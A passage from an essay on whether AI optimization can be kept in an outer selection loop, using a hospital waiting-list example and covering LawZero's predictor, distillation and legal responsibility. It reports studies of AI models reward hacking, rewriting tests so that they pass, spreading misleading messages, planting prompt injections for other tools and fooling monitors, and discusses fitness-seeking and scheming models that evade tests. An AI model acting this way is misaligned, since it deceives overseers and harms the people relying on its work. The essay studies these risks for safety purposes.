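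The argument depends on the model being a predictor, and the paper leaves open how well that describes models after reinforcement learning. Rewarding a model for results may weaken this worry, but only by bringing back the risk that Anthropic's coding experiment demonstrated.

### What LawZero answers

LawZero avoids part of the problem by having its predictor estimate whether a statement such as "under this plan, sick patients will fail to get appointments" is true, instead of guessing what text would come next. If a hostile AI wrote the plan, the predictor can take that into account, and it doesn't need to continue in the same voice. This protects the scorer but not whatever writes the plans, which still has to produce text.

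A hidden goal might also arise inside the predictor. Bengio and colleagues address this with their sparsity argument, which holds that causing a harm that is hard to bring about would take coordinated errors, and that few predictors make such errors. They apply the argument whether the errors come from a search inside the weights, an ordinary mistake, or an explanation of the data that involves a hidden schemer.

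This is a better answer to accidental goals than to the conditioning argument. Their theorem counts departures from the honest posterior, and Hubinger's predictor needn't depart from it. If a hidden schemer were the best explanation of the data, an honest predictor would report that. Bengio and colleagues expect a broad prior to give little weight to theories that could support a difficult harmful plot, but they offer this only as an intuition.

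They also respond to the problem of *eliciting latent knowledge*, which is how to get a model to report what it has worked out internally. In the standard example, a camera points at a diamond in a vault. A model could correctly predict that the camera will keep showing a diamond, while representing internally that a thief will take the diamond and put a screen in front of the lens. Similarly, the hospital's scorer could correctly predict a recorded wait of 21 days using an internal model of the hospital in which hundreds of patients never get through on the phone, but the managers would see only the predicted wait.

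LawZero's design is meant to put such knowledge into words. A component called the Explainer proposes plain statements relevant to the question, such as "many callers give up before anyone answers." The predictor gives each statement a probability, and these probabilities feed into the final answer. Training penalizes inconsistent probabilities, so an explanation that sounds good but doesn't support its conclusion should make the predictor less accurate. Auditors can also read the statements.

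Mythos 5 shows why that penalty has to work. It gave fluent reasons for its attack, but they didn't support the conclusion. Järviniemi and colleagues note that, in an earlier incident, Anthropic found that a monitor would probably have missed the attack because the model's reasoning made it look acceptable. LawZero would train its predictor very differently, but nobody has yet tested whether the penalty is strong enough to stop this kind of reasoning.

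Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that eliciting latent knowledge is "not fully resolved". A network may represent some things that words can't express, so the Explainer could never state them. A search hidden in the weights might also produce coherent explanations while skewing the answers that matter for safety. Bengio and colleagues reply that such a search would have to either show up in the explanations or sustain the coordinated errors that they expect to be rare. Their reply therefore again depends on sparsity and on two quantities that nobody can yet measure.

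Their safety argument also leaves out adversarial queries and prompt injection, which is text containing hidden instructions for the model reading it. This matters when a loop's sampler can't be trusted, because the sampler writes the text that the scorer reads. A sampler with a hidden goal could put instructions to the scorer inside a hospital plan, much as Mythos 5 tried to plant instructions for other people's coding tools.

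## Does the optimization stay outside once the loop is running?

Best-of-n keeps its optimization outside the model because the sampler gets no feedback on which draft was selected. In most working loops, developers put earlier scores into the sampler's prompt, train the sampler on previously selected drafts, or replace it with a version whose plans turned out better. These changes help the system reach high scores faster, but they do so by moving part of the search into the model.

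### When the sampler sees its scores

Suppose the hospital's loop gives the sampler three earlier plans with their predicted waits: 36 days for text reminders, 33 for evening clinics, and 27 for shorter registration desk hours. If the sampler is a capable language model, it can work out that the score improves when registering gets harder, and propose closing the online form. Its weights haven't changed, but while it writes that answer it is searching for plans with low recorded waits, which is inner optimization, even if it lasts only as long as the prompt.

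Researchers call it *in-context reward hacking* when feedback of this kind raises the score without improving the work. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) is an early demonstration. GPT-3.5 acted both as an author, editing college application essays, and as a judge, scoring them from 1 to 10 against a written rubric. Over five rounds the judge's scores rose well above those of human graders who used the same rubric, and in the last round the human scores fell.

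The judge was also part of the problem, and its scores seem to have drifted because it read the same history as the author. A second copy of the judge, which saw each essay without the surrounding conversation, gave scores close to the human ones. The gap between judge and human scores also stopped being statistically significant when the author and judge saw different numbers of earlier rounds. GPT-4 had a milder version of the problem, and both models are now long out of date.

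Later models have a related weakness. In *COBALT*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models programming problems with the expected answers of two example tests swapped, so that no correct program could pass them all. After each attempt, the model saw one test it had failed. All six models tested, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, got worse over the rounds. Claude's accuracy kept falling, whereas it kept rising when the tests were correct.

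Little of this looked like deliberate cheating. For most of the models, the most common error was to reinterpret the problem until the wrong test made sense. This is arguably too much trust in feedback rather than an attempt to gain points, but in both cases the model replaces a correct program with one that fits a faulty scorer. Reinforcement learning on results made such errors more common. Chen and colleagues counted 229 from the small model Qwen3 8B before this training and 855 afterwards. When they included wrong tests in the training data, the count was 85.

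Feedback doesn't always strengthen the search, though. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) built simulated versions of 32 real regulations as they stood before the authorities closed known loopholes. A model wrote strategies and a simulator scored them. The model rediscovered 54 per cent of the loopholes when it wrote one large batch of independent drafts, but only 43 per cent when the same number of drafts was spread over rounds, with a growing list of closed loopholes in the prompt. The model was small by current standards, and a stronger one might make better use of the list.

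A prompt can also outlast the conversation. Many companies keep standing instructions for their model and let software revise them whenever a revision scores better. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes one such revision in a system for finding defects. The revision raised the share of explanations that an AI judge approved from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent by adopting vocabulary that the judge tended to approve, but it made the system no more precise at identifying defects. The exploit sits in a text file that shapes every later answer. People can read the file and restore an earlier version, which they can't do with a habit in the weights. But Wahi points out that even a short, readable edit can have effects that are hard to foresee.

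Evolutionary loops can also pass on exploits, because a winning program becomes the example from which the sampler writes its next versions. In *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026), a loop searched for rules about which parts of a text a language model should keep in its working memory. One program scored well because the scorer never checked how much the program kept. In a later run, a program that had altered code it was supposed to leave alone overtook the best legitimate program, which the search then dropped. The researchers went back and reported the legitimate program. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) tries to prevent this with a second agent, which reads each high-scoring program and keeps suspected exploits from being used as examples.

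### When winners become training data

Selection can permanently change the model if developers train it on the selected outputs. This is a form of *distillation*, which trains a model to produce directly what a slower procedure had to search for. Repeating the cycle of selection and training is called *expert iteration*, because the slow search serves as the "expert" that the model learns to imitate.

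AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself chess, Go and shogi in 2017, is the classic case. Its neural network looks at a position and outputs two things, a probability for each legal move and an estimate of who will win. Training goes round this loop:

1. Before each move, a tree search tries out 800 continuations. It favours moves that the network rates highly and moves that it has not yet explored much.
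2. The program plays a move, usually one that the search visited often.
3. When the game ends, the rules determine the winner.
4. Training adjusts the network so that its move probabilities match how often the search visited each move, and its estimates match who actually won.
5. The improved network guides the next round of searches, which are therefore stronger too.

After many cycles, the network's first guess resembles what the search once needed hundreds of trials to find, but the network doesn't absorb everything. DeepMind rated AlphaGo Zero at 5,185 with the search and its network alone at 3,055, which is still the level of a strong professional. Because the rules of Go define winning exactly, the network is at least learning the right thing.

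The hospital's criterion is less exact. Suppose the managers run best-of-10, train the sampler to imitate the winners perfectly, and repeat. With the probabilities used earlier, telephone-only registration makes up 1 per cent of the original sampler's drafts, 9.6 per cent after one cycle, 63 per cent after two and 99.996 per cent after three. Three cycles of best-of-10 are equivalent to one round of best-of-1,000, because the best of ten winners, each the best of ten drafts, is the best of a hundred, and a third cycle makes it the best of a thousand.

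By that stage, the scorer is still easy to fix, but fixing it hardly helps because the sampler almost always produces the telephone plan. With ten drafts per request, even a perfect scorer would have an alternative to choose only about once in 2,300 requests.

A model like this may have no goal and may only have memorized one plan. But if the winning plans come from thousands of hospitals, there are too many to memorize, and "whatever makes the recorded wait short" is a compact summary of them. Hubinger's toy model has the same pressure towards search. If the model learned that summary, the criterion in the scorer would also exist as a disposition in the weights, where nobody can read it.

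### Do the scorer's flaws survive the transfer?

Developers already routinely train models on selected outputs. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) lists Llama, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 2.5 among the models whose training included this. It also proves that picking the top-scoring draft makes a fault more common if higher-scoring drafts are more likely to have it, and less common if they are less likely to have it. In the first case, choosing from more drafts makes the fault more common still.

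The experiments used models with a deliberately introduced fault and tested methods that train a model to agree with itself. These methods generally reduced reward hacking but increased flattery. Training a model on its own outputs without any selection also produced much of the reduction in reward hacking. So part of distillation's effect doesn't depend on the selection criterion, which makes the outcome harder to predict from the scorer alone.

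*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) tests this more directly. The task is a number puzzle in which a program must reach a target from given numbers. The model can edit both its answer and the file that tests it. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote about 16,000 solutions, and the researchers kept the 15,599 that passed the test, as a developer normally would. About 1.2 per cent of those had cheated, for example by rewriting the test so that it always succeeded.

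Smaller models trained on these solutions almost never cheated. The researchers then trained them with reinforcement learning, rewarding them for passing the test. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B now cheated on more than 96 per cent of problems in the final evaluation, though both had stayed honest under the same reinforcement learning without the distillation. Qwen2.5-7B cheated by rewriting the test, which was one of o4-mini's tricks. Llama3.1-8B went through the same two stages and hardly ever cheated.

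Testing a distilled model can miss the problem. A developer who checked right after distillation would have found nothing wrong, because the cheating appeared only after further training on the flawed test. The result therefore doesn't show that distillation alone is enough to cause cheating.

Even a perfect scorer might not solve this, since distillation copies the reasoning as well as the result. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, researchers gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems that each included one wrong test, and told it to pass the tests even if that meant writing in a special case. They took ten samples per problem, kept only honest solutions, and trained the model on them with that instruction removed. The model then cheated more than before, though it cheated less when they left the instruction in. Half of the honest solutions had reasoning that mentioned the tests,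 and about a third stated an intention to pass them, so the model probably learned to think about the tests without being prompted to. The researchers don't believe this explains cheating by leading models, because it depends on an unusual change of prompt. But a developer who audits only the winning outputs can miss what a model is learning from them.

### When an audience picks the winners

The scorer can also be a group of simulated readers. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) had two small language models write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two versions. Twenty readers, all simulated by GPT-4o-mini, chose between them, and the model then trained on the version the majority preferred. This is best-of-2 followed by distillation. The table shows how often simulated readers preferred the trained model's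 messages to the untrained model's, and how many of the trained model's messages contained misrepresentation or disinformation.

| Task and model | Preferred over untrained model | Misleading messages, before → after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sales, Qwen | 50.1% | 0.9% → 1.4% |
| Sales, Llama | 56.3% | 2.3% → 2.4% |
| Elections, Qwen | 52.4% | 5.7% → 7.0% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
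| Social media, Qwen | 55.4% | 1.7% → 4.0% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.8% | 7.8% → 6.6% |

The better-known figures in the paper's abstract sound more alarming: a 6.3 per cent gain in sales with 14.0 per cent more deceptive marketing; a 4.9 per cent gain in votes with 22.3 per cent more disinformation and 12.5 per cent more populist rhetoric; and 7.5 per cent more engagement with 188.6 per cent more disinformation and 16.3 per cent more encouragement of harmful behaviour. The increases in harm are relative. The 188.6 per cent, for example, is a rise from 1.66 to 4.79 per cent of posts, under a variant that also trained the model to predict readers' comments. Some pairs also combine different runs. The Llama model that gained 6.3 points in sales misled readers only 5.7 per cent more often than before, and the 14.0 per cent comes from the other variant.

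Still, misleading messages became more common in five of the six cases, even though the prompts told the models to stay truthful and the selection pressure was about as weak as possible. Choosing the better of two drafts can at most double the frequency of any behavior. Qwen's rate of disinformation on social media more than doubled, which hints that training increased it more than selection had. But an exact doubling would have meant about 34 such posts across the 1,024 news stories, and the trained model wrote about 41, so the excess could easily be chance.

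The readers were simulated, but in one check El and Zou asked real people to compare pitches, and those people preferred the trained model's 56 per cent of the time. The written criterion was "what readers like". It did not explicitly reward falsehood, and an auditor could have read it without finding anything to object to.

### Choosing among models

Choosing between finished models changes which weights the hospital uses, although, unlike training, it doesn't alter the weights of any model. Suppose a supplier offers eight versions of the sampler. After three months the managers keep the one whose plans led to the shortest recorded waits, and the supplier builds the next eight from it. A single choice among eight can make a disposition at most eight times as likely to end up in use. Eight such choices over two years could make it up to 8^8, or about 17 million, times as likely if each generation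 inherits the last winner's tendencies.

A version that discouraged registration would do well in this selection, even if no training run had rewarded it for doing so. Bengio and colleagues therefore extend consequence-invariant training to the choice between saved copies of a model.

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* considers what kind of model such contests favour. It defines a *fitness-seeker* as an AI that aims at being selected, or at something very close to that, such as a high score. One kind, the *reward-seeker*, aims for a high score on its current task. Another, the *influence-seeker*, aims to be the model people keep using, and will accept a lower score to achieve that.

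Training might produce such models, the argument goes, because their goals are simple and fit every situation in which selection happens. A *schemer*, which wants to be selected so that it can later pursue some other aim, must also reason that being selected serves that aim. Training never rewards this extra step, so it might fade and leave a fitness-seeker behind. Redwood Research says fitness-seekers are far from certain to arise, and treats its types as idealized cases with blurry boundaries.

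Reward-seekers and influence-seekers differ most in how easily people can catch them. Developers could test a model by truthfully offering it control of its own training inside a sealed container. A reward-seeker that believed the offer would set its reward to the maximum, because it doesn't care what happens to it afterwards. An influence-seeker would behave well, since it might lose its place if it misbehaved. If developers then discard every model that fails, or train it until it passes, they select for models that such tests don't catch. Redwood Research thinks competition makes this likely, because a company that keeps finding misaligned models must use one anyway, train against the warning signs, or fall behind.

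The same distinction matters if the hospital saves money by using one model as both sampler and scorer. A reward-seeking scorer has little reason to score the sampler's plans leniently, since only its own score counts. An influence-seeking scorer might reason that if it reports a bad plan, the managers will replace the model, including the scorer itself.

### Why builders let the search move inside

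Outer selection costs money on every request, while training is mostly a one-time cost. Suppose, using invented figures, that a draft costs one cent, the hospital group's loop draws 100 drafts per request, and distillation costs 20,000 dollars. A distilled model that does as well with one draft saves 99 cents per request, so it pays for itself after about 20,200 requests. A hospital with one waiting list would never make that many requests, but a company with millions of users would make them within a day. Its users would also get their answers without waiting for a scorer.

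Performance also favours moving optimization into the model. An old objection to tool AI is that a system trained on results can learn things that a fixed outer procedure can't supply, such as which facts to look up, which line of thought to drop and when to stop. While building R1, its reasoning model of January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek tried a tree search modelled on AlphaZero's, with pieces of an answer in place of moves. Text has far more possible continuations than a board game, and when DeepSeek capped their number, the search tended to get stuck on mediocre answers. A scorer good enough to guide each step was also hard to train. Reinforcement learning on whether the final answer was right worked much better.

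On the simulated regulations, with an equal number of drafts, reinforcement learning rediscovered 61 per cent of the real loopholes, compared with 54 per cent for best-of-n and 53 per cent for an evolutionary loop. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the weight changes, which kept leading the search to new kinds of drafts, while the frozen model stayed close to what it would have written anyway. But on 20 invented regulations with planted loopholes, the evolutionary loop did about as well as reinforcement learning. When the researchers moved those regulations to fictional worlds, best-of-n found 61 per cent of the loopholes and reinforcement learning found 52 per cent.

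The strongest systems optimize both in an outer loop and inside the model. Africa and Mani describe reasoning models in the style of OpenAI's o1 as sampling several chains of reasoning and selecting among them. The automated alignment researchers described earlier went further, because they ran an outer loop around agents whose underlying model Anthropic had already trained to reason and act. The outer loop is easy to see in such a system, but a good part of the search happens inside the agents.

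### What it takes to keep the search outside

The hospital's managers can, with some effort, keep their own loop from adding to the optimization inside the model. They have to keep the winning plans out of any training data, which is difficult if the supplier trains its next version on customers' conversations. A contract clause would prevent that, but it wouldn't keep a later model from being trained on plans that the hospital publishes.

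They also have to keep scores out of the prompt. This may hurt performance less than builders assume. The loop described at the start, which showed its sampler earlier programs regardless of their score, was competitive with ShinkaEvolve. If the managers want to build on winners, they can limit the number of rounds, have someone examine each winner before it goes back in, and use a scorer that is given only the plan, not the history. Stored instructions and notes need the same care as weights, because software that revises them to raise the score is in effect training the system.

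Mathematicians who use AlphaEvolve already do part of this by hand. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, they start with short trial runs, look for cheating, and restart with a better objective. One of them found a program that had defined its own list type and changed what "length" meant for it. A restart discards whatever the run had built up around the old scorer, which a distilled model can't do.

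Choosing the sampler is the hardest part. To avoid selecting for effects, the managers would have to compare versions on old records and ignore which one had reduced waiting times. Few managers would agree to that, and fewer could defend it to their patients.

Even if a hospital did all this, the model that generates all its drafts might have already learned to look for outputs that score well when another company trained it.

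## Who bears responsibility for the danger in the selection criterion?

Suppose the sampler has no hidden goal, the managers adopt the telephone plan in good faith, and a patient who spends 39 days trying to get through becomes seriously ill. It is natural to hold whoever chose the selection criterion responsible, which could mean that their choice caused the harm, that they deserve blame for it, or that they are legally liable.

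One of these claims can be true when another is false. A manager who relies on records that an auditor wrongly certified can help cause the harm without deserving much blame. A software company can owe a patient compensation for a defective product even if it took all reasonable care. And a manager who knowingly picks a misleading criterion deserves blame even if a colleague catches the bad plan before anyone falls ill.

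### What the choice of criterion causes

If the scorer had counted from each patient's first call, the telephone plan would have come last of the four, so the choice of criterion helped cause the harm. But the harm also required the sampler to write the plan and people to carry it out. The criterion stands out among these causes mainly because people can read and change it before the loop runs.

LawZero's design leaves several choices of this kind to people. Bengio and colleagues call the definition of harm a "normative decision" and want people to make it. People also set the guardrail's threshold for each output and the limit on added risk over the whole deployment. A stricter overall limit allows less risk, but it also counts more predictors as dangerous, so the theorem may give weaker assurance that training won't produce a dangerous one.

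Another, less obvious choice is to have the guardrail treat withholding an output as the cautious option. At the hospital, patients also fall ill while they wait, so blocking every plan harms people too. Yet the guardrail doesn't count the illness a plan would prevent. Bengio and colleagues say that settings where withholding carries risk need a separate analysis.

They also concede that defining harm well enough to withstand optimization would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. Their argument doesn't require such a strong definition, because the definition affects only the guardrail and the safety analysis, and the predictor isn't trained to get around it. This is less reassuring for the hospital, because its loop will tend to find plans whose harms the definition leaves out.

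The 2026 guarantee also doesn't cover deliberate misuse, which Bengio listed in *Introducing LawZero* among the dangers that the organisation's work should reduce. Fornasiere and colleagues would therefore restrict access. They suggest that a public version might need only two rules: users may ask only about facts, and may not ask how people or other agents would behave. The second rule would stop someone from asking how an expert chemist would make a drug. Read literally, it would also stop a hospital from asking whether patients will keep ringing a busy line.

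In *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix*, Goldman (2026) reports that Bengio is very confident that AI without hidden goals is possible, but doesn't think a technical solution is enough. He worries that even a safe method could become "a tool of domination". LawZero has appointed a board partly to help decide whom to work with and how to share its research, but the board can't choose the selection criteria that later users will write.

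### If the power itself is the problem

Nielsen (2025) goes further in *ASI existential risk*, arguing that the basic danger of a truth-seeking superintelligence is the power it confers, whether people or an out-of-control machine wield it. Deep understanding of nature can serve good and bad ends. Quantum mechanics helped produce semiconductors and much of modern medicine, but also nuclear weapons. Nielsen doesn't discuss a predictor without goals, but his argument doesn't depend on the system having any.

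He argues that guardrails don't remove this danger, because armies, open-source groups and others will draw the line between safe and dangerous knowledge in different places and can strip out protections. He cites researchers who needed only a few hundred dollars to retrain an open model so that it gave far more help with pandemic agents. An external guardrail could be even easier to remove, since anyone with a copy of the predictor could run it without the surrounding code. A goal that people can easily edit helps the hospital's managers, but it would also help a criminal who had the same software.

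A terrible criterion does little harm in a loop too weak to find anything that satisfies it, so the people who make the search powerful, and those who distribute it, also contribute to the danger. Nielsen adds that safety is a property of a system in a particular environment. He compares this to fire safety, which required far more than safer matches.

Nielsen's argument fits some loops much better than others. The hospital's managers could have closed the online form without any AI, so their loop gives them hardly any new power. A loop that designs viruses might give its users a great deal of it. His conclusion also depends on whether there are cheap, devastating technologies to discover, which he admits nobody knows. He accepts that safe superintelligence would have to be aligned, but he complains that companies already have commercial reasons to pay for alignment work, which speeds up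 AI development, while work on institutions and defences is underfunded.

### The manager, the vendor and the clerk

Blame normally requires that a person knew, or should have known, what might happen and could have done something about it. Matthias (2004) argued in *The responsibility gap* that neither condition may hold for machines that learn as they operate, because their makers and operators may be unable to predict or control them. It would then be unfair to blame anyone, so society must either give up such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm they do.

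The hospital's loop leaves a smaller gap than that. The scorer's rule is readable, the sampler's weights don't change, and the winner is a plan in plain English that someone must approve. The managers may not have foreseen telephone registration, but they could have foreseen that some plan might move waiting to a place where the records don't include it, since the inspectors in Phoenix had reported this in 2014. People often deserve blame for ignoring a kind of harm even when they couldn't have predicted its exact form. The gap would be wider if the loop carried out its own plans every hour, or if the winner were a program that nobody could understand.

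Suppose first that a manager wrote the criterion. She started the clock at registration because the records held that date for every patient. How much blame she deserves depends on whether she asked what happens to patients before they register. If the booking staff warned her and she ignored them, she deserves a lot of blame.

If a vendor supplied the scorer, it may know more than she does. A company that sells the same scorer to 40 hospitals might notice that six of them have received plans that make registration harder, a pattern no single customer could see. Much of the blame moves to the vendor if it keeps that to itself or treats the formula as a trade secret, but stays with the hospital if the vendor explains the start date clearly and lets customers change it. Bengio's plans for AI agents could split the criterion in a similar way. In his interview with the careers advice organisation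 80,000 Hours, he describes using the predictor to estimate how likely an action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal. The customer might write one goal and the vendor the other, and each might assume that the other had accounted for the patients who never register.

The clerk who approves the winning plan could also be blamed, though he sees only the plan, its predicted wait of 21 days and a button. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, describes how blame for a failure in an automated system can fall on the nearest human operator, who had little control over it. The term comes from the crumple zone that protects a car's driver, but a *moral crumple zone* protects the technology's reputation at the operator's expense.

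One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A control room light went out when the system signalled a valve to close, and the operators thought the valve had closed when it had actually stuck open. The light tracked only the command, much as the hospital's score tracks registrations rather than patients.

Even a conscientious clerk could approve a seriously bad plan. Suppose he reviews 250 winning plans a year, one in 50 is seriously bad, and he catches nine out of ten of the bad ones (all invented figures). He will still approve a bad plan about once every two years, and his name will be on the approval. Whoever designed the process could have calculated this beforehand. It would be unfair to blame the clerk for those approvals, particularly if he had two minutes per plan and no other figures to look at.

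But being the last person to approve a plan doesn't excuse everyone. A clerk who also answers the registration phones may know better than the managers that hundreds of callers never get through. If he had the authority to reject the plan and approved it without mentioning the problem, he shares the blame. His responsibility depends on what would have happened if he had said no. If his supervisor would have approved the plan anyway, his signature gave him very little control.

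### Accident, misuse and the pressure behind them

Discussions of AI risk often sort harms into accidents, where a system does something its users didn't intend, and misuse, where someone uses it to do wrong. The telephone plan is an accident if the managers didn't understand it, and misuse if they saw the problem and adopted the plan anyway to earn a bonus.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argue that this split between accidents and misuse draws attention to the last step before the harm, usually a technical fault or a person's bad conduct. It leaves out *structural* risks, which come from the way a technology changes people's incentives and the situations they face. In their example, some historians think that tight timetables for moving troops by rail pressured governments to mobilise early before the First World War, which would be neither a railway accident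 nor a misuse of the trains.

A structural explanation of the hospital case starts with the incentive to shorten recorded waits. Suppose a health ministry ranks hospitals by recorded wait and gives more money to those with the shortest. One hospital counts from the first call, adopts the shared queue and reports 31 days. Its neighbour counts from registration, adopts the telephone plan and reports 21. The neighbour gets the extra money, although its patients wait almost twice as long. The first hospital then has a strong reason to copy it, and replacing one careless manager wouldn't change that.

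The ministry could fix this by making every hospital start the clock at the first call, so it bears some responsibility even though it had no direct role in the loop. Zwetsloot and Dafoe present the structural view as an addition to the other two, and that seems right. If a manager could blame the ranking and the ministry could say it only published figures, nobody would be accountable for what happened to the patients. Pressure may reduce the manager's blame, but she still chose what to count.

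### When no person wrote the criterion

A hospital could ask a model to write the scorer, and this works well enough that people will do it. In *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 wrote reward functions, the scorers used in reinforcement learning, for simulated robots. These functions outperformed those written by human experts on 83 per cent of 29 tasks. But people still supplied the measure of success for each task, which the system used to choose which reward functions to keep and improve.

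Automatic tuning can also determine what a criterion rewards. In one of the robot-arm experiments, a fitting procedure set the weight on safety to zero. The researchers chose the procedure and its objective, but no person chose the zero weight.

Suppose the managers ask a model for "a program that scores plans by how long patients wait". The model writes one that counts waiting time from registration, because every record has that date, and nobody reads that line of code. Unlike the manager in the earlier case, these managers didn't choose the rule. But they chose to delegate it, wrote the request, and let the program pick plans for real patients. They can deserve blame for delegating carelessly, which is different from knowingly choosing a bad rule. If a pipeline also adjusts the scorer every night, they may not know which version picked a given plan unless someone has kept a log.

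Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, propose two conditions for responsibility to be more than nominal. The system must respond to the relevant facts and to the relevant reasons of the people in charge, and its behaviour must trace back to at least one person who understands what it can do and accepts responsibility for it. The telephone plan fails the first condition, whoever wrote the scorer, because the managers wanted patients to be seen sooner and the loop responded only to the records. Whether it fails the second depends on whether anyone at the hospital understood the scorer before using it.

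That person would need to know when the clock starts, which patients the records miss, and what sorts of plans win in trial runs, but wouldn't need to follow every line of code. She would also need some evidence that doesn't come from the scorer, such as a list from family doctors of patients who have tried to register and failed. *AI Safety* (2026) similarly calls for independent verification and operational controls around LawZero's predictor.

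She must also be able to act on what she knows. At the least, she needs the power to change the criterion and to reject a winner without first proving it harmful. She also needs time to do so before the plan becomes hard to reverse. The hospital can reopen an online form in a day, but it can't quickly replace a booking team it has dismissed. If her budget depends on the recorded wait, she may formally have all these powers and still be unable to use them.

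LawZero wants people to define harm, but its design leaves part of the definition to the model. In the 2025 proposal by Bengio and colleagues, the guardrail checks each output against many plausible readings of a safety rule and blocks it if it is too likely to violate at least one of them. A person might write "harm to patients", and the model would infer that this could include people who give up trying to register. Using many readings makes the guardrail more cautious, but much of the criterion's content then comes from the model. Someone still has to check whether its readings cover the patients who matter. Fornasiere and colleagues are themselves unsure whether AI can handle the responsibility that human scientists take on when they decide which questions matter.

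### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act (2024) places duties on *providers* and *deployers*. A provider develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and then sells it or puts it into use under its own name. A deployer uses a system in its work. A hospital that builds a loop for its own use can be both. The clerk is normally neither, because the deployer is the organisation with authority over the system's use.

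The Act's most demanding duties apply only to uses it classes as high-risk. They include using a system to judge, on behalf of a public authority, whether a person is eligible for essential services such as healthcare, and using one to sort emergency patients by urgency. The hospital's loop ranks plans and doesn't assess individual patients, so it may well fall outside both categories, even though the telephone plan keeps people from getting care. If the managers used a similar loop to decide which emergency patients to see first, it would be high-risk.

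The provider of a high-risk system must manage its foreseeable risks and keep documentation that includes what the system is designed to optimise for, so the selection criterion becomes part of the legal record. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A hospital would be unlikely to meet that standard if it assigned oversight to a clerk who had two minutes for the task and no power to refuse.

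The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for most high-risk duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for listed uses such as emergency triage, and to August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. A hospital should therefore check which timetable applies to its system.

A customer becomes a provider if it substantially modifies a high-risk system or gives an ordinary system a new purpose that makes it high-risk. Suppose a hospital rewrites the criterion in a vendor's triage system. The hospital takes on the provider's duties if the vendor didn't plan for the change in its original assessment and the change affects the system's compliance or intended purpose. If the vendor planned and documented automatic tuning in advance, the tuning doesn't count as a substantial modification, and the vendor remains the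 provider even though no person wrote the resulting criterion.

Authorities can fine organisations that break the Act, but the Act doesn't set up a scheme to compensate injured patients. Product Liability Directive 2024/2853 deals with compensation. EU countries must write it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after that date. The previous 1985 rules still apply to older products.

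The Directive treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but not that the manufacturer was careless, so a manufacturer can be liable without being to blame. Courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, they can also presume a defect or a causal link that the injured person has shown to be likely.

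A patient harmed by the telephone plan would still face a difficult case against the vendor. The Directive covers software but not information as such, so the vendor could argue that its program only supplied a forecast. It could also argue that the managers chose to act on the forecast, but this argument is weaker because a third party's contribution to the harm doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability to the patient if a defect also caused it.

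Under the Directive, someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, counts as its manufacturer. The modifier isn't liable for a defect in a part that the change didn't affect. A consultancy that replaced the scorer's waiting-time rule and sold the result to other hospitals could be liable for the new rule, but not for an old fault elsewhere in the software. An AI system can also change substantially by continuing to learn. If that learning stays within the vendor's control, the vendor can't escape liability by showing that the defect appeared only after the sale.

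If the hospital only used the software as supplied, it isn't the manufacturer, and the patient would have to claim against it under national law. In many countries the patient would have to show negligence, so the court would ask what the managers should have known about the weeks before registration and what they could have done, which are much the same questions as in the argument about blame.
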